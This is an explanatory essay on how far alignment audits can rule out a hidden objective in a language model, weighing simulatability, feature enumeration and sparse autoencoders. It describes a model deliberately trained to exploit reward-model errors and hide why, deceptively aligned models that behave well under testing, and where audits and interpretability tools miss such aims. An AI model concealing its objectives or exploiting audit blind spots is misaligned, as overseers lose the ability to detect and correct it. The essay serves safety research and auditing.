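# What Transparency an AI Safety Audit Needs to Rule Out a Hidden Objective

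## What an audit for a hidden objective has to establish

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether an AI model pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. The hardest to detect is a hidden objective, which shapes the model's behaviour but which the model does not reveal under ordinary questioning or testing. Anthropic's research post *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) argues that such audits are needed because safety testing mostly checks whether a model ever appears to behave badly, and a model with a secret motive can appear to behave well.

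When auditors find no hidden objective, someone has to decide how strongly that clean result supports the claim that the model has none. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's workings auditors must see, or what they must be able to prove, before a clean result justifies this claim. Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means.

### Weights, activations and features

Today's language models are neural networks, which are very long calculations built from simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Large models have billions of them. Software converts incoming text into numbers, and each layer of the network combines the numbers from the previous layer with its own weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece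 of text. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed afresh for every input.

A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It runs the network on an example, scores the output, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, and makes those changes. It then moves on to the next example, repeating the process a huge number of times. Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule but not the calculation the network ends up performing, and two quite different calculations can earn the same score.

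Chatbots usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements of answers, and training then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. To create a deliberate case of this, Anthropic researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make various odd errors (all invented), such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit such errors and never to admit why. The resulting chatbot adds chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replies vaguely that it adds depth of flavour. The chocolate is a symptom of the hidden objective, which is a high score from the reward model.

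An auditor with white-box access can examine a network's weights and activations, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access gives the auditor every number in the network, but the numbers are unlabelled. Anthropic reports that a neuron, a single unit of the network, rarely stands for one concept that people recognise. Researchers therefore look for features, the concepts or variables that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted mixture of many neurons. They can find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a small number of active features from a large learned list. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active. When the chocolate-loving model wrote a recipe, Anthropic's researchers found features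 for reward-model errors active among the features for cooking. They switched those features on and off and established that the chocolate depended on them.

### Why a denial is harder than a finding

Auditors need only one example to report a hidden objective, but they have to tie the odd behaviour in it to an aim. A model that puts chocolate in an omelette recipe could simply have made a mistake. To show that an aim is behind the behaviour, auditors could, for instance, use that aim to predict further odd behaviour, or alter the model's internal representation of it and see the behaviour change. Once they have done so in one case, the finding stands, however little they know about the rest of the network.

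To rule out a hidden objective, an audit has to support a claim about every place in the model where one could be, or every situation in which it could show. Harmless answers can't establish this, because even a million of them are compatible with a harmful answer to the next input. That may be tolerable for ordinary faults, which tend to appear about as often in testing as in use, but a hidden objective need not follow that pattern. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, points out that a deceptively aligned model, which looks well-behaved because it is playing along with the training process, might misbehave only in situations that its developers can hardly simulate. An auditor may therefore learn very little from testing more inputs of the usual kind.

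The denial itself can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

On the every-input reading, the claim is that for every input in some set *X*, the model does not act on a hidden aim. The auditor has to specify *X*, for example as every text up to a certain length or every request that a particular product lets through. The claim is only about what the model does, so it is still true if the network contains machinery for pursuing a hidden aim but no input in *X* can activate it.

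The no-mechanism reading excludes that machinery as well, because it requires that no component of the network, or combination of components, implements a hidden objective. This claim is stronger than the every-input claim and implies it for any *X*, since no input can make the model act on an objective that no mechanism implements. The reverse inference fails, which matters in practice because developers often train a model further after auditing it, and the new training could activate a mechanism that no input reached before. The stronger claim also requires a definition of what it means for part of a network to implement an objective.

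The low-probability reading replaces "never" with the claim that the probability of *A*(*x*) is less than some stated ε, for *x* drawn from the distribution *D* of inputs that the model meets in actual use. How much reassurance this gives depends on the volume of use and the damage one act can do. With ε at one in a billion conversations, a service that handles a billion conversations a month could still produce about one such act a month. The claim also depends on *D*, and nobody has a sample from *D* before release. Auditors have test inputs, which resemble real use more or less closely, and a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently on them.

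### What "transparent" can mean

These claims about a model are separate from what an auditor can see in it. Much of the vocabulary for describing that transparency predates chatbots. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote about systems that predict things like credit risk or deaths from pneumonia. He found that people meant several different things when they called a model "interpretable", and he distinguished three levels at which a model can be transparent. He was not writing about hidden objectives, so applying his terms to audits extends them.

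Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is vague, but he thinks human cognition is so limited that the vagueness can cover only a few orders of magnitude. He therefore argues that no type of model is transparent by nature. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, becomes opaque with enough inputs, and a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

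Within simulatability, he distinguishes the size of the model from the length of one run. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, keeps the distinction and uses the decision tree as its example. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that leads from a root to leaves, each of which holds an answer. The tree can contain a very large number of tests while the path from the root to any one leaf stays short. So a person may be able to follow any single run of a model that is too large to take in as a whole.

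Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one test in a medical decision tree might pick out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that in a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Explaining a positive weight as "vaccination raises the risk" would be badly misleading. An auditor couldn't tell this from the weight alone, because the explanation of one part can depend on what the other parts are.

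Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model leads to a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but there is no such proof for deep learning. If there were, and developers could use it to derive which calculation their training would produce, they would have less need to audit the finished model for objectives. Because they can't, the auditor has to start from the trained network.

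Lipton distinguishes all of these from post hoc explanations, which give people useful information about a decision without showing how the model reached it. Post hoc explanations include the reasons a chatbot or a person gives for a decision, such as the remark about depth of flavour. By definition, asking a model for its reasons does not reveal a hidden objective, so the debate over audits is mainly about transparency in the stricter senses.

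Hubinger makes a different distinction, between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it, for example by answering "what does attention head X do?" (an attention head is one of the components of current language models). Worst-case transparency means being able to answer questions about the entire model, such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?" An investigator working on best-case questions can start with whatever is easiest to read and stop at any point having learned something, but can't rule out X while part of the model remains unread. Hubinger thinks alignment is mostly a worst-case property, because people need to know that no part of the model is dangerous, and the safety of one part doesn't show that. Deception might be in the parts that nobody has managed to read. He adds that it might also be in the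 way readable parts interact, in which case explaining every part separately could still miss it.

He does think that understanding a model piece by piece could eventually make it possible to check the worst-case property directly, once the whole model is understood. But he expects other routes through his sequence of transparency levels to be easier.

The term "worst-case" is ambiguous here. Hubinger's question is about what the model contains, and a negative answer to it supports the no-mechanism reading. In computer science, a worst-case guarantee is commonly a justified claim that some property holds on every input in a stated set, which is the every-input reading. The two readings are not equivalent, and neither is equivalent to any of Lipton's levels.

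### Two small programs

The Collatz conjecture, which goes back to the mathematician Lothar Collatz in 1937, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 12, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. From 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232.

A program could take a number *n*, follow its sequence, and output "safe" if the sequence reaches 1 and "unsafe" if it never does. If the sequence enters some other loop, the program can detect this by storing the numbers it has already visited. If the sequence grows forever, the program never finishes, so an endless run also counts as "unsafe". The program takes perhaps ten lines of code. A person can hold it in mind, work through a run with pencil and paper, and explain what each line is for. By Lipton's first two standards,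 it is about as transparent as a program can be.

Nobody knows whether any input makes it unsafe. *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n&lt;2^N* (Angeltveit, 2026) describes a proof of the conjecture as something that "appears to be out of reach with current techniques". *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that a computer search using thousands of parallel workers found that every number up to 2<sup>71</sup> reaches 1. Barina's running tally, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, has since moved slightly further, to 2075 × 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which still leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked.

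Searches for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture are relevant to audits because they can rule out whole classes of inputs without testing each one. A search that works upwards can drop a number as soon as its sequence falls below its starting point, since all smaller numbers have already passed. Every even number falls at the first step. Every number of the form 4*a* + 1 goes to 12*a* + 4, then 6*a* + 2, then 3*a* + 1, which is smaller than the starting number when *a* is at least 1. These two cases cover three quarters of all numbers without any individual tests. Angeltveit groups numbers much further and estimates that a check up to 2<sup>72</sup> would have to examine fewer than 0.02% of them individually. As the range grows, that share shrinks towards zero, but the count of numbers that need individual attention grows without limit. A better method therefore extends the check to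 a larger range, but not to every input. It can also yield partial theorems. By Angeltveit's account, a check up to 2<sup>75</sup> would show that any loop other than 4, 2, 1 must have at least 2.3 trillion steps.

It does, however, establish the every-input claim for a user who will only ever enter numbers below Barina's limit, and for those inputs the chance of an "unsafe" verdict is zero. So the choice of the set *X* can determine whether a claim is proven or remains open with little hope of a proof.

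In one respect, the Collatz program is harder to check than a language model. A language model reads texts only up to some maximum length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and one pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations. With unlimited computing power, an auditor could try every input. This is impossible in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long.

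The other program is a decision tree with a million leaves that recommends doses of a drug. The tree is balanced, so its paths are all about equally long, and since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million, each path has about 20 tests. Each test has a plain description, and anyone can follow the tree for a single patient in a minute or two. But nobody can hold the whole tree in mind at once, because it contains 999,999 tests and a million doses. A person who read one item per second, day and night, would need 23 days to get through them and would by then have forgotten nearly all of them.

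A computer can still prove things about a decision tree with a million leaves, even if no person understands the tree. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that no patient under 12 ever gets more than 50 milligrams. The computer finds every leaf with a higher dose and uses the tests on the path to that leaf to work out whether a patient under 12 could reach it. If each test compares one quantity with one threshold, the computer only has to compare ranges, which is little work for an ordinary machine. If a patient under 12 could reach one of these leaves, its path describes a patient who would get the forbidden dose. Otherwise, the property holds for every possible patient, including those on whom nobody tried the tree. A property check is a test or proof of one stated property, such as this one.

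This check is weak because it covers only properties that someone has stated. If the tree's builder wanted to sell more of the drug, they could raise the dose slightly in thousands of leaves while staying within the limit. The tree would still pass, with every test described honestly and every single dose looking defensible. The aim would exist only as a pattern across leaves, and a machine can look for that pattern only after somebody has thought of it and written it down, for example as a comparison with the doses in a medical guideline. Hubinger's worst-case properties include those that people recognise when they see them but have no inputs to bring out, and his main example is deceptive alignment. There is no agreed way to write "pursues a hidden objective" as a formula a machine can check, whereas "no child gets more than 50 milligrams" is easy to write that way.

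A person can completely understand the Collatz program, but nobody has been able to give the guarantee for it, whereas the tree has the guarantee but is beyond complete human understanding. Anyone deciding what an alignment audit needs therefore has to choose between these standards, and there are four main positions. Some hold that an auditor must be able to simulate the model, because nobody can vouch for a calculation they can't follow. Others hold that every part of the model must have an explanation, so that an objective has nowhere to hide. A third position is that the audit must deliver a guarantee for every input in a stated set, whether or not anyone understands how the model works. Finally, some would settle for a known detection rate, which is the share of flawed models that the audit would flag. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting flaws and letting auditors look for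 them, as Anthropic did when it gave four teams its model with a planted preference for chocolate without telling them what was wrong with it.

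## The view that an auditor must be able to simulate the model

Of the four positions on what an audit needs, this one requires the auditor to take the least on trust. If a model met Lipton's standard of simulatability, an auditor could work through all of it with pencil and paper. They could then check the developer's account of the model, the results of a tool that might have missed a feature, or a written explanation against the calculation itself. Any hidden objective that affected an output would do so through steps the auditor had carried out.

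### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a similar argument for courts and hospitals. Rudin objects to using a second model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and because its users don't know which cases those are, they have little reason to trust it in any of them.

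An explanation that matched every output of a model could still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can use race to reproduce a score that doesn't. Auditors face the same problem with objectives, since an explanation fitted to a model's outputs can predict them well and still be wrong about the model's objective.

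She proposes building models that need no separate explanation. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

By Rudin's account, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example doesn't show that a few rules can replace a large neural network such as a language model. Her claim that simple models usually do as well is about structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. She also thinks that what counts as interpretable depends on the domain, so she doesn't demand full simulatability everywhere. One policy she considers would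 bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, but nobody has an interpretable model that performs as well as a modern chatbot. Her reasoning may justify keeping chatbots out of some decisions, but it doesn't provide a way to audit one.

### The cost of doing it by hand

For each token (piece of text) that a language model processes, every active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The active weights are the ones the model uses for that token, since some models use only part of their weights at a time. A model with a billion active weights needs about two billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 63 years for one token and 19,000 years for a reply of 300 tokens, not counting the operations needed to process the question.

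Reading Lipton's "reasonable time" loosely doesn't help much. If an hour is reasonable, it allows 3,600 operations, and one token needs more than 500,000 times as many. Ten thousand people working with perfect coordination could finish a token in a little over two days, but each would have done 200,000 sums and none would know what the model had been doing.

People start making mistakes when simulating a model long before the model is so large that the arithmetic would take years. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that becomes a probability) and a neural network with only three units in its hidden layer.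 The models took between two and five numbers as input and output yes or no. For the two models that needed arithmetic, a worksheet guided participants through every sum. Participants then had to predict the model's output if one input changed slightly, without blanks for redoing the sums.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Predicted the answer for a changed input | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
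| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would score 50% on either task, and the 54% for neural networks was not significantly better than that. With decision trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their operation counts varied less. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that this may start to happen above about 100 operations. They add that they tested no other kind of model at that size, so the cause could be something about neural networks rather than the number of operations. A trained auditor would surely make fewer mistakes than these volunteers, but two billion operations is 20 million times as many as 100.

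### Whether people who can simulate a model catch its mistakes

People can predict the outputs of a small enough model quite well, so it is possible to test whether this helps them notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

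Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. The test of error detection used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked how odd the apartment was.

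The experiments show that better simulation doesn't automatically bring better detection. They don't show that being able to simulate a model makes people worse at auditing it, because the people who saw eight coefficients simulated the model worst and were also in the group that corrected less.

The researchers' own use of the model gives stronger support for transparency. They thought of the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that extra bathrooms would make the model's price too high. An auditor's job is more like theirs than the participants', because an auditor looks for inputs on which the model fails. But the researchers benefited from seeing what one coefficient implied for all apartments, which they could have done without calculating any prices.

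### Following a calculation without understanding it

*AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, shows how different these two abilities can be. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One with 432 parameters reads ten numbers in order and outputs the position of the second largest, and it is right for 95.3% of random sequences. It keeps sixteen values in memory and updates them after each number. One run takes 2,880 multiplications and nearly as many additions, which a person could do by hand in a little over an hour and a half. The network is therefore simulatable on a generous reading of "reasonable time".

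ARC's researchers put substantial effort into this network but could explain only part of it. Two of the sixteen units together track the largest number so far. A few others track what the largest number would be if a particular recent number were missing. This is useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to them. Most of the eleven units that ARC hadn't worked out are densely connected, and the same analysis didn't work on them.

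ARC judges an explanation by whether it lets someone deduce the network's accuracy from the weights, without running samples. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The largest network it claims to understand more or less fully has 32 parameters. For its 432-parameter network, ARC would regard even matching the precision of random sampling with the same amount of computation as a major breakthrough.

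After a clean result, an auditor still faces much the same question as in ARC's test, which is how often the model departs from what it should do on inputs nobody has tried. The test is therefore relevant to an audit, though it may seem too strict for an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a bad aim and doesn't need its exact accuracy. Running 100 sequences by hand would take about 160 hours and give the accuracy to within about four percentage points, and the person could carry out every step of ARC's network without understanding why the steps work. A computer could get the same estimate from those sequences almost instantly.

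### Predicting the model instead of running it

A weaker version of the view requires only that the auditor can predict what the model will do with new inputs, an ability researchers call counterfactual simulatability. The auditor does not have to do long calculations, so in principle a person could make these predictions for a model of any size, much as people can predict a colleague's behavior without knowing any neuroscience.

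The changed-input task of Slack and colleagues is a mild form of this test, and people did no better than chance on a network with three hidden units, even with their own earlier calculation in front of them. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see inside the model underestimated the price it would give the three-bathroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, as a sensible person would. Auditors could easily make the same kind of assumption about a chatbot. Where they don't know how it behaves, they may assume it does what a well-behaved model would do, but a hidden objective would make it behave differently.

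An auditor can also score well on such a test without knowing anything about a hidden objective. Suppose a model acts on one in only one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 99% chance of including no such case, so an auditor who always predicts normal behaviour would probably get a perfect score. To extend that score to other inputs, the auditor needs a reason beyond past predictive success to think that the model works the same way on them.

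### Letting another AI do the simulating

Any computer that can run a model simulates it perfectly, so an AI assistant has to contribute something more, such as a description short enough to read or a search for inputs on which the model goes wrong. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, could describe small networks that predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Liu and Yang had planted a known relationship in most of the networks. When Astra had all the weights in its prompt but no tools, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, finding an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. In the failed runs, it replaced the numerical sweep it had planned with an approximation around one average patient.

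With a calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator hid the weights and returned only predictions. Its success therefore depended on running the networks repeatedly, which is a form of testing.

Other attempts to have language models read weights directly support the same conclusion. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image networks with about 125,000 parameters. Claude did accurate local calculations, but Ahmed attributes the rest of its performance to familiarity with public datasets and doubts that it traced the computation. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that frontier models can inspect small language models by reading their weights, but only in a very limited way and mostly with heuristics.

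An AI can still test a model well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on data from real stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. They mixed these with eight clean models and showed Astra only the models' predictions. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model, and on average the formulas captured 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, so a person would struggle to grasp one as a whole. Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

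The flaws, however, were large, and the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to report. Each flawed subgroup, for example, held between 6% and 13% of the training patients. Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors, and missed it in all three attempts. A flaw that affected one patient in a million would hardly change how well a formula fits, so these results provide little evidence about rare triggers. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all runs, 60% of its checkable reports failed the researchers' check, though most of these described real steps in the model that were too small to count.

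An auditor who relies on an AI assistant such as Astra also has to trust it, because Astra is itself a network that nobody can simulate. Simulation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The auditor can compare Astra's descriptions with the model's outputs, but only on inputs that somebody runs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The dose check on the million-leaf decision tree showed that an auditor can verify some claims about a model without being able to simulate it. If the set of inputs *X* is small enough, a computer can also try them all, so people only have to recognise bad outputs. A defender of simulatability could answer that a hidden objective is harder to specify than a dose limit, and that if nobody can follow a language model, nobody should use one where such an objective could do serious harm. This is a coherent position on deployment, but it assumes that simulating a model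 would settle whether it has a hidden objective, which is not true in general.

Whether simulatability is sufficient depends on what the auditor can simulate. Following single runs, however accurately, shows only what the model does on those inputs. Holding the whole model in mind can be enough if the model is as simple as Rudin's rule list, because its three rules and default sort every possible defendant into a few groups with a known answer for each. A reader therefore knows what the list will predict even for defendants it has never been tried on. The Collatz program is just as short, but its loop can repeat any number of times, and no one has found a way to sort all its inputs into cases with known answers. Language models are far too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, so an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden objective by understanding the model would have to understand it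 one part at a time.

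## The view that every part of the model must be explained

Lipton's standard of decomposability suits an auditor who has to work on one part of a model at a time. The argument for applying it to audits is that some part of the model must implement a hidden objective, so people who have explained every part will have come across it.

This view has two forms. In the comprehension form, auditors explain each part and how the parts combine to produce the model's behaviour. In the enumeration form, they list every feature and check each for danger.

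### From understanding a model to listing its features

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early version of the comprehension form. The post gives its author's own interpretation of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher with whom he had discussed the subject at length. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions, and Olah thought researchers could reverse this process for a neural network. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network, and people could understand it with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. Olah also expected the concepts inside models to become clearer until models reached roughly human ability, after which the concepts might stay precise but become alien to people.

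The enumeration form of this view comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They want to be confident that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive people. Nobody can test every input, but an auditor with a complete list of the model's features could instead try to establish a claim about every feature. People could get through even a long list. At one feature a minute, without breaks, one person would need 57 years to check 30 million features, but a hundred people would need seven months. Elhage and colleagues think such a list could also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for, because in a sense it covers everything the network does.

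They add that although a complete list would make it easy to show that a model has no feature for deception, a model that knows much about the world probably has one, since it couldn't follow the plot of a crime novel otherwise. The auditor would therefore need to make a subtler claim, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of neurons or features, with the connections between them, that carries out some task. So even the enumeration form requires some knowledge of how the parts work together.

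Olah (2023) returned to the proposal in *Interpretability Dreams*. Like Hubinger, he thinks safety depends on the worst case, such as whether a model will ever lie. A complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", but he calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that depends on further progress in finding features and in handling very large numbers of them. He is optimistic about the numbers partly because features seem to come in families, such as one feature for each combination of a word and a language. People might then understand millions of features the way they understand a large database, by knowing how it is organised. He accepts that AI may have to examine many of the features, though he too worries about having to trust it.

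### Why the features are hard to find

Neurons are not the obvious parts to list, because they rarely stand for one concept each. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers in its activations).

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover the original:

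*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*<sup>T</sup> is the same table with rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance *I<sub>i</sub>*:

*L* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

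Suppose there are five features and *h* has only two numbers, so *h* is a point in a plane. If all five features are active most of the time, the network performs best when it represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. If each feature is rarely active, the network can store all five as arrows around a circle, 72 degrees apart.

The network reads a feature back by computing how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a suitable negative constant cancels the 0.31 readings, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so only feature 1 is left.

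The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each then has a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. After applying the constant and ReLU, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and omits the two that are present. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two features that aren't neighbours are active together on only about one input in 2,000. Dropping three features would cause errors on about 3% of inputs. Training that minimises the average error therefore favours superposition.

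A network can represent more features when each one occurs more rarely. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people whose names probably occur less than once in a million tokens. They also showed that a small network can calculate with features in superposition, by training 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. They suspect that real networks behave like noisy versions of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. Their direct evidence comes from toy models, and they say it is unclear how much of it applies to real networks.

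They see three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the features after training, or reduce it in training and then decode what is left. They believe all three are possible for toy models and very difficult for large ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Sparse autoencoders belong to the second approach. For an activation *x* with *n* numbers, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a much longer list *z*, and the second half, the decoder, uses *z* to reconstruct *x*:

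*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the network's activations, and the matching entry in *z* indicates how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + λ‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub>

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of *z* and so penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, with λ setting the balance between the two. Some versions instead fix the number of active entries, which researchers call L0. Neither term refers to what a direction means or to how the network uses it. Researchers hope that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately from a few directions only if it has found the network's own features.

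In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to produce each activation, so they knew exactly which features an autoencoder should find. They gave four leading types of autoencoder the right number of entries and the right L0.

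In the more realistic version of the test, some features were active about once in 16 activations and others only about once in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, which means that the squared error of their reconstructions was 29% of the error from always guessing the average activation. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were the most frequent ones. This is a serious problem for an audit, because a feature that triggers a hidden objective could be extremely rare. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions, but the other three types recovered almost none.

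Even the choice of L0 can corrupt the whole list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, each entry mixed in parts of other features that were positively or negatively correlated with its own. In a language model, an entry for French poetry might include a negative component of the feature for Harry Potter.

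Comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error, the usual method, wouldn't reveal this mistake. At an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with the wrong features had a squared error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so researchers who chose the lower error would discard the correct list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a measure that finds the right L0 in their artificial cases. In the small language model Gemma-2-2B, it gives the L0 at which the autoencoder is best at isolating known concepts. By this measure, most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. That was the worse mistake in their experiment, since many entries were still correct when the L0 was too high.

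### What is missing from the lists

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they can't count how many are missing, but they can measure what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied this remainder, which they call dark matter, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of it. The other half seems to differ in kind, with fewer features that a bigger autoencoder might still learn, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder itself may introduce some of this error. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. A longer list of features may therefore leave much of the remainder unexplained.

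The gap also affects behaviour. Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text, and Engels and colleagues found that the harder half of the remainder causes a proportional share of that decline.

The entries on the list may be less informative than they look. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, every direction in the decoder had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. At one common setting, this version had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary autoencoder. A language model given descriptions of its entries could tell which texts would activate them with about 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary version.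 The restricted autoencoder also did about as well when the researchers used its entries to change one fact in Gemma's answers while leaving others alone.

Those 37 degrees leave a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score also dropped, so training does contribute something. They present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such. An auditor can still conclude that a list of plausible, well-labelled entries is weak evidence that the model uses those features. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that, unless strict conditions hold, problems of this kind can have more than one solution, so two different lists might fit the same activations equally well.

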